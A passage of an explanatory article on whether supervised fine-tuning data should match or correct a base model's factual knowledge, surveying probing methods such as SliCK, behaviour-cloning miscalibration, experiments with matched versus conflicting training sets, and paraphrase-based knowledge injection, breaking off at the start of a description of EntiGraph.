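# Should instruction-tuning data match what a language model already knows or correct it, and how far can fine-tuning go beyond pre-training?

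## What a language model knows before fine-tuning, and how that is tested

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers first pre-train it on a vast body of text, which produces a *base model*. They then fine-tune the base model on much smaller sets of examples so that it answers questions and follows instructions. The model learns most of its facts during pre-training, but the example answers used in fine-tuning also contain facts, which can agree with what the base model already knows, add to it or contradict it. Researchers disagree about which kind of facts to use, and about how far fine-tuning can take a model beyond what it learned in pre-training. Settling either question requires a way to test what the base model knew before fine-tuning.

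### The stages of training

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) released the data for every stage of training. Pre-training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, code, academic papers and other text. The only task is to predict the next token. Nobody marks which sentences state facts, but a model learns the capital of France because giving "Paris" a high probability in the right places improves its predictions. A model's *parametric knowledge* is the set of facts it can produce from its weights alone, with no documents in the prompt and no search tool.

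The next stage, "mid-training", used 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. A final stage of training on long documents produced the base model. The Olmo team deliberately included some instruction data and worked reasoning in mid-training, so base and fine-tuned models are less distinct than their names suggest.

Next comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also called instruction tuning when the examples teach the model to follow instructions. Each example pairs a prompt $x$ with a target answer $y$. In the notation of *Select and Improve* (2026), SFT adjusts the model $\pi$ to maximise

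$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

the log-probability of the given answers. This is the same kind of objective as in pre-training. What changes is which tokens count: the training settings in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the older OLMo 2, apply the SFT loss to the assistant's tokens only. In the SFT data for *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, that leaves 27.0 billion of 44.5 billion tokens.

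Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce an answer, whatever it contains. The loss treats a token that sets a polite tone the same way as a token that names a birthplace. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) describes the two signals as intertwined: a factual example teaches the model how to answer and also requires it to state particular claims.

Reinforcement learning (RL) supplies no target answer. The model writes its own responses, a reward function $R$ scores them (often 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect), and training maximises the expected score:

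$$\sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[R(x,y)].$$

If every response to a prompt earns zero reward, RL has no successful response to strengthen. Many developers add a step between SFT and RL that trains the model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. This order is more a convention than a necessity. For example, Ettinger and colleagues also built a variant, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, by applying RL directly to the base model.

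Post-training uses far less data than pre-training. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) list 7.1 trillion tokens of pre-training for AMD's Instella-MoE, followed by about 2.9 million supervised fine-tuning examples, 150,000 preference pairs and 29,800 reinforcement learning prompts. For Olmo 3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens for pre-training and 45 billion for all of post-training, less than 0.8% as many.

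### Three answers to one question

Suppose a base model was trained only on text from before 2006, and an SFT example asks, "What is Pluto?" An annotator might write any of these three answers.

- "An icy world that orbits the Sun beyond Neptune." The model would say this anyway.
- "An icy world with a bright, heart-shaped region on its surface." This is true, but a space probe photographed the heart only in 2015. The model has nothing on the matter, and nothing against it.
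- "A dwarf planet, not the ninth planet." This is also true, and it contradicts the model, which learned from thousands of sentences that Pluto is the ninth planet.

*In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025), which also uses Pluto's demotion as an example, calls the three relations familiar, novel and dissonant. Familiar fine-tuning data are *matched data*. Novel and dissonant data together are *correcting data*, meaning true answers that the base model lacks or would contradict.

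A training target can match what a model already believes and still be false, as "the ninth planet" would be for this model when asked about Pluto. Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, built a training set of such targets by taking questions that a base model got wrong and using its own wrong answers. The training loss also doesn't measure whether a target is true. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) points out that a model can't distinguish an update that contradicts its prior knowledge from a falsehood. An annotator can check whether Pluto really is classed as a dwarf planet, but the training procedure has only the model's old probabilities and the new target.

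### Probing a base model

To sort real training data into these kinds, a researcher has to know which facts the base model holds. Those facts are stored in billions of numerical weights, and nobody can read them directly. Becker and colleagues call this parametric knowledge latent and treat every method of measuring it as an approximation.

Asking a model a question once is a poor way to approximate what it knows. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking a model where the Empire State Building is. The reply can change with the wording of the question and with the rule for choosing tokens. Picking the most likely token at each step can produce a wrong answer even when the model assigns a higher overall probability to a correct one. A correct reply may also be a lucky guess.

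With base models there is the further nuisance that they continue text and do not reliably answer questions. Give one a bare question and it may well carry on with more questions. The usual remedy is *few-shot probing*: the researcher puts a few solved examples in front of the question, so that the natural continuation is an answer in the same format. To ask what kind of work Ron Konopka does, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first show the model four questions of the same form with their answers. Nicolas Roeg is a film director, Crystal Geoffré an actor, Maurice Blondel a philosopher and Javier de Burgos a politician. Then comes Konopka's name and a blank. (The right answer is "geneticist".)

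Ren and colleagues used a simple version of this, giving each base model multiple-choice questions in medicine, history, engineering and law and treating its answers as what it knew. This test is easy to run, but a blind guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, so some of the facts counted as known are lucky guesses.

### SliCK

Gekhman and colleagues (2024) asked each question many more times, using a method called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge) that has since become a common reference point. They tested Google's PaLM 2-S base model on EntityQuestions, a dataset of short questions with one answer each, made from entries in the Wikidata database. The procedure for each question is as follows.

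1. Draw ten different prompts at random, each with four solved examples of the same type of question.
2. For each prompt, record the *greedy* answer, which the model produces by taking the likeliest token at every step (temperature $T = 0$).
3. For each prompt, also draw 16 *sampled* answers, in which the model picks tokens partly at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often ($T = 0.5$).
4. Compare all 170 answers with the reference answer by exact match.

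$P_{\text{Correct}}$ is the share of answers that are correct. It has one value for the 10 greedy answers and another for the 160 sampled answers, and the two values together determine the class.

| Class | Greedy answers correct | Sampled answers correct | Example, with reference answer | Share of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all | any number | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
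| MaybeKnown | some, not all | any number | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | none | at least one | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | none | none | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The first three classes together count as Known, which is a generous standard, since one correct answer in 160 samples is enough. For Scott McGrew, the greedy answers included "film director" and "actor", and the samples included "musician" as well as the correct answer, "journalist". The model may have a faint association between McGrew and journalism, or it may just be guessing common occupations. The share of training questions classed as Unknown also varied widely by question type. It was under 5% for "Which country is it located in?" and over half for "Where was this person born?", since a country is easier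 to guess from a name than a birthplace is.

A question can also be labeled "Unknown" even though the model gave a correct answer. Several places in the United States are named Benedict, and a model that correctly located a different one would score zero. Exact match also rejects correct answers that are worded differently. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that had failed to match and found that 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases and four were correct at a different level of detail.

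More important for the dispute over training data, the Unknown class includes both gaps in knowledge and false beliefs. For Benedict, the model offered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, which looks like ignorance. If it had said "Louisiana" 170 times, that would look like a firm belief, but the label would still be Unknown. The heart and the dwarf planet in the Pluto example would both get this label too.

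Even so, the classes predict how well a model answers questions after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on other facts, with training stopped at the best point, the models answered at least 95% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly. On Unknown questions, no variant got above 3.2%, however long the training ran. Gekhman and colleagues also tried classifying questions by having the model judge whether a proposed answer is true. When they set this method to label a similar share of questions Unknown, the fine-tuned model answered noticeably more of those questions correctly, so the label was less accurate. The label was also less accurate when they used fewer than ten prompts.

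One way to avoid the labelling problem is to invent facts, which no model can have seen. The 2024 study discusses this option but does not use it, for two reasons. Entirely fictitious facts are unlike most new knowledge, which usually concerns people and places the model has already come across. And giving a real person a made-up attribute, such as a London birthplace for Barack Obama, may overwrite an existing fact instead of adding a new one. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) nevertheless uses invented facts that deliberately conflict with the model's knowledge, and lists this among its limitations.

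### Known on one test, unknown on another

Whether a fact counts as known can depend on the test. When asked for the capital of Toledo District, the model gave Punta Gorda as its greedy answer under some of the ten prompts and Belmopan under others. A researcher who used a single prompt would have classified the fact as known or unknown depending on which four examples the prompt contained. Scott McGrew's job is classified as Unknown if only greedy answers count, but as Known if sampled answers count too.

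Whether a model can recall a fact may also depend on the direction of the question. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give the example that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may name the club when asked about Oasis but fail to name the band when asked about the club. They therefore say that a model *encodes* a fact if it supplies the missing piece, more often than not, in at least one of two tasks that first show it the original Wikipedia passage up to that point. It *knows* the fact only if it does the same on all four questions asked without the passage, two in each direction. A model can easily encode a fact without knowing it, so they distinguish what a model stores from what it can recall. Results on the stricter test also depend on whether the model may write out some reasoning before it answers.

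Other studies measure knowledge differently. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) has the base model complete each fact in several sentence templates and sorts the facts into five levels by the share of completions that are correct. Becker and colleagues, who work with long answers, test recall of each claim separately. Results also differ between studies that use SliCK. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) used 20 prompt variations and found 46.6% of facts HighlyKnown and about 16% Unknown, compared with 24% and 36% in the original SliCK study. Whether a fact counts as "Unknown" therefore depends on the model and the test, so two studies of the effects of unknown facts may cover rather different facts.

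### Two ceilings

The question of how far fine-tuning can go beyond pre-training is partly about facts, meaning which true statements the tuned model can make from its weights alone, and partly about abilities, meaning which tasks it can carry out. The answers can differ because a model can sometimes work out a proof from steps it already has, but it can't work out a stranger's birthplace.

Fine-tuning can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at recalling facts. The scores that Ettinger and colleagues collected for comparison with Olmo 3 include two models fine-tuned from the same base, Qwen 2.5 32B. Alibaba, which developed the base, fine-tuned one for general use, and DeepSeek fine-tuned the other on reasoning written by its larger model R1. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, Alibaba's version scores 15.7 and DeepSeek's scores 70.3.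 On PopQA, which asks short factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects, Alibaba's version scores 28.0 and DeepSeek's scores 26.7. Nobody picked the reasoning examples to teach what PopQA asks, so fine-tuning on other data might still add facts.

The base model matters for abilities as well as knowledge. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites a theoretical result that ties how much exploration RL needs to how often the base model already samples a good response. Fine-tuning is called *elicitation* if it mostly makes existing knowledge and skill easier to access, and *knowledge injection* if it adds new facts to the weights.

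Researchers hold three views on what SFT answers should contain. The matching view, which Becker and colleagues defend, is that answers should stay within what the base model already knows, because targets beyond that train the model to guess and so to *hallucinate*, or present false statements as fact. The correcting view is that fine-tuning should supply true facts that the model lacks or gets wrong, because matched data leave those gaps and errors in place. The boundary view is that questions the model cannot answer are useful for teaching *abstention*, which means replying "I don't know" or leaving out a detail. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) notes that such training now builds on SliCK-style probes.

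## The view that training data should match what the model knows

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate whoever wrote the target answers, which researchers call *behaviour cloning*. The writers are usually people who can look things up, or a larger model, and either may know things that the model in training does not. The case for matched data starts from how a model behaves when it imitates answers that rely on knowledge it lacks.

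### Imitating someone who knows more

Leo Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, derived the answer from one line of probability. Let $x$ be what the demonstrator writes, and let $h$ be information that the demonstrator has and the model lacks. The model can't condition on $h$, so the closest it can come to the demonstrator is an average over the values $h$ might take:

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h).$$

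(Every term also depends on the question, which the formula omits.) Drawing $x$ from this average is the same as drawing $h$ from the model's prior $P(h)$ and then writing what the demonstrator would have written on seeing that value. The model therefore guesses the missing fact and writes as if it had seen it.

Suppose the question is when an obscure chemist was born. The model has a vague idea. It puts 40% on 1912, which is right, 35% on 1913 and 25% on 1921. The annotators look the year up and state it flatly, whatever it is, so $P(x \mid h)$ is 1 for the sentence naming year $h$ and 0 for any other sentence. Then

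$$P(\text{“born in 1912”}) = 1 \times 0.40 + 0 \times 0.35 + 0 \times 0.25 = 0.40,$$

$$P(\text{“I'm not sure”}) = 0 \times 0.40 + 0 \times 0.35 + 0 \times 0.25 = 0.$$

A perfect imitator gives the right year in 40% of its samples and a wrong year in 60%, with the same confidence each time. It never expresses uncertainty, because an annotator who knew the year wouldn't. Always picking the most likely answer doesn't help much. The model would then always answer 1912, which happens to be right, but it would answer just as confidently about the next chemist, for whom its most likely year is wrong.

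A model trained to imitate annotators also copies how often they admit ignorance. If annotators fail to find the year for one chemist in twenty and say so, and nothing in the questions shows which chemists those are, the best imitation is to say "I don't know" 5% of the time, regardless of what the model knows. In Gao's example, a person with more common sense than the model asks for information less often than the model should, and the model learns to ask at the person's rate.

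A wrong guess also affects what the model writes next. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, published the same sum two months before Gao and worked out this further consequence with a small game. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's play. When the model has to play without being told where the prize is, it picks each box with probability ½, which is reasonable. But in all its data the opened box held the prize. Having picked box 1, the model applies Bayes' rule to its own choice and concludes

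$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{chose 1}) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1,$$

when the right figure is still ½. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Their cure is to treat the model's own output as an intervention, which carries no news about where the prize was, while still treating what comes from outside as evidence. In the birth-year case, a model that has just written "1912" continues as a text would in which a knowledgeable author wrote "1912". It may go on to work out the chemist's age at the end of the war.

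The model can also know more than the demonstrator. Gao argues that it will then learn to gather information it doesn't need and discard it, so its decisions will be as poor as the human's. This is less dangerous, but it wastes effort and makes the model look more ignorant than it is. One model can have both problems in different fields. The mismatch can also be in skills rather than facts. A model that is worse than its teacher at mental arithmetic will learn to use a calculator too rarely, because it copies how often the teacher needed one.

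In principle, the remedy is to put everything the demonstrator knows into the prompt, which leaves no hidden $h$. Gao thought this was impractical because so much of what people know goes unstated, and noted that if the developer forgets something, the model guesses it with no sign that anything is missing. Gao was more hopeful about reinforcement learning because an overconfident model earns less reward, though a model can also learn to exploit flaws in the reward.

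### The same gap in robotics

Researchers who train simulated robots by imitation had already proved a version of this result. In their field the teacher is often a program that can see the whole map, while the student sees only what its camera shows. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, showed that the best imitation policy for a student is the teacher's policy averaged over all the situations that look the same to the student:

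$$\pi^{\text{IL}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi^{\text{teach}}(S) \mid f(S) = o\right],$$

where $S$ is the true situation and $f(S)$ is the part of it that the student observes.

Their example shows how bad the average can be. An agent faces four doors. The first has a reward of 1 behind it and a code lock, whose code the agent can learn by trial and error. The other three are unlocked. Each time, one of these three, chosen at random, gives a reward of 2, and the other two give −2. A teacher who knows which door is good always opens it. The student doesn't know, so it learns to pick among the three unlocked doors at random, for an average return of $(2-2-2)/3 = -\tfrac23$. It never tries the code, because the teacher never needed to. Saying "I don't know" is a similar safe option for a language model, and well-informed writers hardly ever demonstrate it.

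Weihs and colleagues had the student imitate the teacher only where it could in principle reproduce the teacher's action, and learn from reward everywhere else. They also varied the teacher's field of view and found that students learned better policies from teachers whose view was closest to their own. The gap vanishes when the teacher's action depends only on what the student can observe, so *RAIL* (2026) trains teachers to meet this condition. Matching training data to what a model knows applies the same idea to text. Becker and colleagues use matched data to reduce how much training encourages a model to make unsupported claims, not to add knowledge.

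Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, considers a "copycat" system that does whatever it predicts its user would do. Christiano grants that the human has inputs the AI lacks, but considers this a minor objection because the AI can predict the human's behaviour from the inputs it does have. On Gao's analysis, that prediction is what introduces the guessing. Christiano takes unequal ability more seriously. In his example, a person stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time, while a robot needs ten seconds to stack them but can knock them over just as a person does. By several natural measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best by always knocking the blocks over.

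### Schulman and Goldberg

The argument reached a wide audience in April 2023 through a talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. As The Decoder reported, Schulman described a language model as holding something like a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers off the graph. If a training example asks for the genre of Star Wars and gives "Sci-Fi", which is already in the graph, the model learns to look up the fact and state it. If an example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives "Solo", but the film is missing from the graph, the model learns to give an answer when it has none. Wrong answers in the training data can also teach a model to withhold things it knows.

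Schulman's ideal was therefore to fine-tune a model only on what it knows, but annotators usually can't tell what that is. The same problem arises when another model writes the answers. After ChatGPT's release, many developers fine-tuned small models on its output, following a recipe called Alpaca. Schulman predicted that these models would learn to hallucinate more, because ChatGPT's answers drew on more facts than the small models had learned.

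Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the talk's argument at more length and described two possible results of training a model on an answer it doesn't know. The model may memorise that one question and answer, which is harmless but of little use, because fine-tuning is meant to teach it to answer other questions. Or it may generalise, in which case the only general lesson it can learn is to make things up. Goldberg concluded that supervised training "teaches the model to lie" and that reinforcement learning is necessary.

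Schulman makes a stronger claim than Gao's formula supports. The formula describes the model's best imitation of a given teacher on questions like those in the training data. It doesn't imply that a few thousand examples with unknown answers will make a model guess more on everything else. Whether they do is an empirical question that depends on how much the model memorises and how much it generalises.

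One reader commented on Goldberg's post that ordinary fine-tuning updates all the weights, so it changes the model's stored facts as well as its habit of answering. On this view, fine-tuning is just more pre-training, which nobody accuses of teaching models to lie. But Gao more or less does, since pre-training also teaches a model to imitate better-informed writers, and Gao counted the hallucinations of GPT-2 and GPT-3 as cases of the problem. Another reader pointed to OpenAI's own results for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in which the supervised models hallucinated less than both the base models and the models that went on to reinforcement learning. A third replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning held only for the largest model. These figures count against Goldberg's confidence in reinforcement learning, but they don't settle how training on unknown facts affects a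 model, because a supervised model differs from its base in many ways at once. Testing that requires varying the answers and keeping the rest of the training the same.

### Correct answers against wrong answers the model believes

Ren and colleagues tried to do this with their multiple-choice questions in four subjects. Their base models were Mistral-7B and the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA-2. They probed each model with five solved examples and counted its choice as knowledge only if the model gave it a probability above 0.5. They then built three training sets of equal size for each combination of model and subject.

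- The *harmonious* set has questions that the base model gets right, with the correct answers.
- The *incompatible* set has questions that the base model gets wrong, with the correct answers.
- The *self-aligning* set has the same questions as the incompatible set, but the target is the wrong answer that the base model chose.

The sets were small, from 534 to 2,518 questions. Each answer came with an explanation, and Ren and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of general instruction data to keep training stable. They tested the tuned models on held-out questions from the same source, on questions in the same field from MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam), and on MMLU questions in other fields. Averaging their results over the 16 combinations of model and subject gives these accuracies, in per cent:

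| Test questions | Harmonious | Self-aligning | Incompatible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 49.1 | 43.1 | 37.8 |
| Same field | 56.0 | 51.2 | 41.4 |
| Other fields | 52.1 | 48.8 | 41.9 |

Harmonious data beat incompatible data in all 48 comparisons. Ren and colleagues report an average advantage of 11.27 points on test questions from the same source, 14.58 on those from the same field and 14.57 on those from other fields. The last figure looks like an error, since the individual results they report average 10.24. The advantage is large either way, but the comparison is a weak test of the matching view because the two training sets contain different questions. Questions that a model gets wrong are harder and may differ in other ways.

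Comparing the self-aligning set with the incompatible set avoids that problem, because the questions are identical. Every target in the self-aligning set is false, but models trained on it outscored those trained on the incompatible set by 5.25, 9.78 and 6.97 points on average, and in 45 of the 48 comparisons. For example, Mistral-7B trained on correct answers to history questions scored 29.35% on other history questions, hardly better than guessing among four options, while Mistral-7B trained on its own mistakes scored 50.11%.

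The comparison doesn't fully separate facts from wording, because the base model wrote the explanations for its wrong answers, while those for the correct answers came from GPT-3.5 or the medical dataset. A model needs to change less to reproduce text in its own words, so some of the advantage may come from wording rather than facts.

#### Putting the facts in the prompt

If the harm comes from forcing the model to state facts it doesn't have, giving it those facts should reduce the harm. For each question in the incompatible set, Ren and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write a short piece of evidence that would let a layperson answer it. They put this evidence in the prompt and trained the model to give the correct answer. At test time the models got no evidence.

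Average accuracy across the three smaller base models rose from 34.80% to 38.77% on the same source, from 35.67% to 45.55% in the same field, and from 36.29% to 44.06% in other fields. Only Mistral-7B on the same source got worse, by a point and a half. Compared with the harmonious results for the same three models, the evidence recovered about a third of the lost accuracy on the same source, roughly 60% in the same field, and roughly 66% in other fields. This is a small-scale version of Gao's impractical remedy, and it mostly works. The correct answers in these examples were the same as before, but the supporting facts came from somewhere else, and the target no longer included an explanation full of claims that the model had to produce unaided.

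#### Mixtures, and what fine-tuning preserves

Ren and colleagues trained models on the incompatible and self-aligning sets mixed in different proportions. The best result most often came from a mixture, although a simple matching rule would predict that fully matched data are best. The best proportion varied with the model and the subject. Training on incompatible data alone did badly.

To explain their results, Ren and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning changed the model's existing knowledge. For each test question, they ranked the answer options by the base model's probabilities and again by the tuned model's, then correlated the two rankings. Across 96 tuned models, they tested whether those with better-preserved rankings also scored higher, after adjusting for the base model's accuracy. The partial correlations were 0.78 to 0.82 for Mistral-7B and 0.56 to 0.87 for LLaMA-2-13B.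 For LLaMA-2-7B they were 0.19 to 0.27, and not statistically significant on any of the three tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning essentially connects instructions to existing knowledge, and that it succeeds to the extent that it leaves that knowledge unchanged.

This correlation doesn't show that preserving old beliefs is what makes fine-tuning work. If a base model ranks the right option first much more often than chance, scrambling its rankings will lower its score almost automatically. The result does show that the changes weren't improvements on balance, since otherwise the models that changed most would have gained.

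Another of their measurements suggests a different conclusion. They calculated the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between each tuned model's answers and those of its base. The best models had moved least (0.16 to 0.24). But the self-aligning data moved LLaMA-2-7B much further than the incompatible data did (0.93 against 0.51), and the same was true of LLaMA-2-13B (0.68 against 0.34). In both cases, the model that moved further scored better. Ren and colleagues explain this by saying that training only on a model's own choices makes its probabilities too sharp. That is plausible, and it would mean that a model's probabilities can become much sharper without much loss of accuracy, as long as they still rank the options in roughly the right order.

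### A lesson hidden in the selection

The poor results of the incompatible set may have another explanation. The set was built to contain only questions on which the model's favourite option is wrong. Because of the probability cut-off of 0.5, these are also mostly firm beliefs, so the set is better evidence about contradicting a model than about filling gaps in its knowledge. During training, the model can lower its loss by taking probability away from its favourite option, long before it learns any medicine or law. This habit would damage answers in every field, including ones the training never covered, and accuracy did fall in every field. Mixing in self-aligning examples would break the habit, since the favourite is then sometimes the target. Evidence in the prompt would also break it, by giving the model a better way to find the answer.

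On this interpretation, which is not a finding of the study, the damage comes from gathering the questions the model gets wrong into one training set. An ordinary training set, with a mix of questions the model gets right and wrong, would do much less harm.

Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *KaFT*, provide some evidence on this, with newer models and a better probe. They took 10,178 questions from the medical exam set MedQA, put each to the base model with its options in ten different orders, and sampled ten answers per order. They then split the questions into four equal groups by the share of correct answers. LLaMA3-8B, fine-tuned only on the group it had done worst on, gave these accuracies on test questions sorted in the same way, next to those of a model fine-tuned on the group it had done best on:

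| Test questions, by the base model's results | Trained on the worst group | Trained on the best group |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly wrong | 28.93 | 7.55 |
| More often wrong | 27.99 | 47.17 |
| More often right | 25.79 | 88.36 |
| Mostly right | 25.08 | 98.75 |

If the model had learned to always avoid its preferred option, it would score close to zero on the questions it knew and about 33% on those where its preferred option was wrong. Instead, it scored about 25% everywhere, the rate expected from guessing among four options. So it seems to have stopped using its knowledge rather than learned to answer against it. Zhong and colleagues note that this model does better than the others on the "mostly wrong" questions, and take the rest of the column as proof that learning conflicting data damages prior abilities. But 28.93% is weak evidence that it learned any medicine. The other model's 7.55%,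 well below chance, shows how entrenched the base model's errors were.

Zhong and colleagues got a different result when they used the whole training set. They compared ordinary fine-tuning on all the correct answers with a version of the self-aligning recipe, which replaced the answers in the worst group with the model's own wrong ones. Averaged over six medical tests, self-aligning scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning by 0.73 points for Mistral-7B, 0.48 for Qwen1.5-7B and 0.93 for LLaMA3-8B, but lower by 0.34 for LLaMA3-3B. These differences are small partly because only a quarter of the training answers differed. On MedQA, the test closest to the training questions, all four models scored higher when trained on the correct answers, by between 0.47 and 4.24 points. So in a natural mixture, true answers that contradicted the model helped it on similar questions and made it slightly worse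 elsewhere.

Zhong and colleagues' other results also favour some correction. Adding back a quarter of the worst group's questions could do better than leaving them all out. The best single group to train on was the one the models knew second best, which they attribute to models having little left to learn from questions they already answer reliably. Their method keeps every question but gives the conflicting ones less weight, and it beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1.06 to 2.40 points on average.

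*Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Domain-specific Data Selection* (2025) reports a similar pattern in three models fine-tuned on medical instruction data. Examples that contradicted a model's knowledge damaged its earlier abilities, and removing the examples that conflicted most improved its results.

### Beyond multiple choice

Ren and colleagues list the multiple-choice format as one limitation of their study, and the work on MedQA has the same limitation. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) points out that multiple-choice answers can be scored from the chosen option alone, whereas free answers require a judgement about meaning. The format also limits what these studies can show about the imitation argument, because a model that has to pick one of four letters can't hedge or leave out a detail. Its accuracy shows whether it lost knowledge but not whether it learned to bluff.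 Gekhman and colleagues ran the more direct test, with questions that models answer in their own words.

Some of the evidence on preservation does come from free recall. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, the tuned models at first moved closer to their base model as the amount of fine-tuning data grew. Past a certain amount, they moved sharply away and their performance fell. The shift was largest when the data consisted of facts that the base model seldom got right. Resetting some of the most heavily changed weights to their pre-training values improved performance significantly. Because this result comes from an intervention, it is stronger evidence than a correlation. It suggests that some of the changes fine-tuning makes are unnecessary and harmful, but not that all of them are.

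Ren and colleagues used only new questions in their three tests. Those are the right tests for a developer who wants a model to answer medical exams in general. But a developer with 500 particular errors to correct would also want to know whether the model had learned the answers it was trained on, which the experiment did not measure.

In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models had learned the examples they were trained on. They fine-tuned models until the loss stopped falling, then turned each example into a multiple-choice question that included the trained answer. They counted an example as unlearned if the model chose correctly in fewer than 20% of repeated runs. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3% of examples were unlearned. Xue and colleagues attribute these failures to five causes, including missing background knowledge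 and conflicts with what the model learned in pre-training. This partly supports the matching view, since models fail to learn some of the data meant to correct them. Most examples did pass the test, but 85% is not the share of new facts that fine-tuning can teach, because the models will have known some of the answers beforehand and recognising an answer is easier than recalling it.

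## The view that fine-tuning can correct and add facts

The experiments so far taught facts with a few hundred to ten thousand questions, usually with one answer to each. A simple explanation for their poor results is that fine-tuning can add and correct facts, but these experiments used too few examples of each fact and methods that were too crude. On this explanation, the training data needn't match what the model already knows. A base model learns the capital of France from thousands of mentions in travel guides, news reports and quizzes, and a fair test of fine-tuning would give a new fact similar exposure.

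### Why one question and answer is a poor lesson

Suppose a developer tries to teach a model that an obscure chemist was born in 1912, with one SFT example that asks for the year and gives it. Both outcomes Goldberg described are possible. The model may memorise the answer to that exact question but fail when asked how old the chemist was in 1940, or it may only become more likely to name a year. Repeating the example doesn't help, because either shortcut still lowers the loss. For the same reason, *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) warns that higher scores after supervised fine-tuning may reflect the answer format or a shortcut rather than new knowledge.

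Rewording a fact makes the shortcuts less useful. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li in which adding paraphrases raised a model's recall of biographical facts from 9.7% to 96.6%. It also cites an experiment that inserted fictional facts into pre-training at intervals. Each exposure slightly improved the model's knowledge of a fact, but the gain then decayed.

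Exact repetition does harm of its own, as Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *KItCAT*, showed with a cheap trick. Each time a model reads a training text, they replace some of the input tokens at random but leave the targets alone. "Michael Chen continues to lead product development" may become "Michael ensures continues to lead product development", and the model must still predict the original next word at every position. In symbols, training minimises

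$$\sum_t -\log p(s_t \mid \tilde{s}_{<t}),$$

where $s_t$ is the true token and $\tilde{s}_{<t}$ is the corrupted text before it. This adds no information about Michael Chen. It only ensures that the model hardly ever sees the same input twice.

They tested it on Mistral-7B-Instruct with two technical manuals, descriptions of 24 fictitious companies and a set of obscure Wikipedia facts. Average accuracy was 13.8% before training, 17.6% after ordinary training on the documents and 27.7% after training with random replacements. On the company data, ordinary training began to overfit within seven epochs (passes through the data), while training on the corrupted versions stayed stable. Training on the original company documents with some words masked scored 26.84%, compared with 22.35% for ordinary training on nine times as much paraphrased text. Combining masking and paraphrasing gave the best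 results. The models still got most questions wrong, so exact repetition was only part of the problem.

Lee and colleagues asked what kind of restatement works best when the total amount of text is fixed. They took 36 documents (computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports) newer than the OLMo 2 models' training data. A language model rewrote each one as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of forum questions with answers. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's multiple-choice accuracy, in per cent, when Lee and colleagues resumed training under its original pre-training conditions.

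| Training text | Facts stated in the document | Facts to be inferred from it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 41.3 |
| Original, repeated | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| Original and paraphrases | 37.5 | 41.7 |
| Original, paraphrases and new forms | 40.3 | 49.2 |
| New forms only | 42.3 | 50.9 |

The first column is surprising because its questions came from sentences in the original, and the new forms contained the answer phrases less often than the original did. Explaining a fact in a different setting apparently helped more than stating it again. But the 1-billion-parameter model gained little, and the model trained only on the new forms was worse at completing statements close to the original wording. The gains were also modest after a hundred exposures to each document.

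### EntiGraph

*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) introduces EntiGraph, a method that generates the related material that a small collection of niche documents lacks on the web. For a familiar subject such as linear algebra, a model learns from lecture notes, forum answers and code as well as textbooks.

1. GPT-4 Turbo reads a document and lists its entities, such as people, places and concepts.
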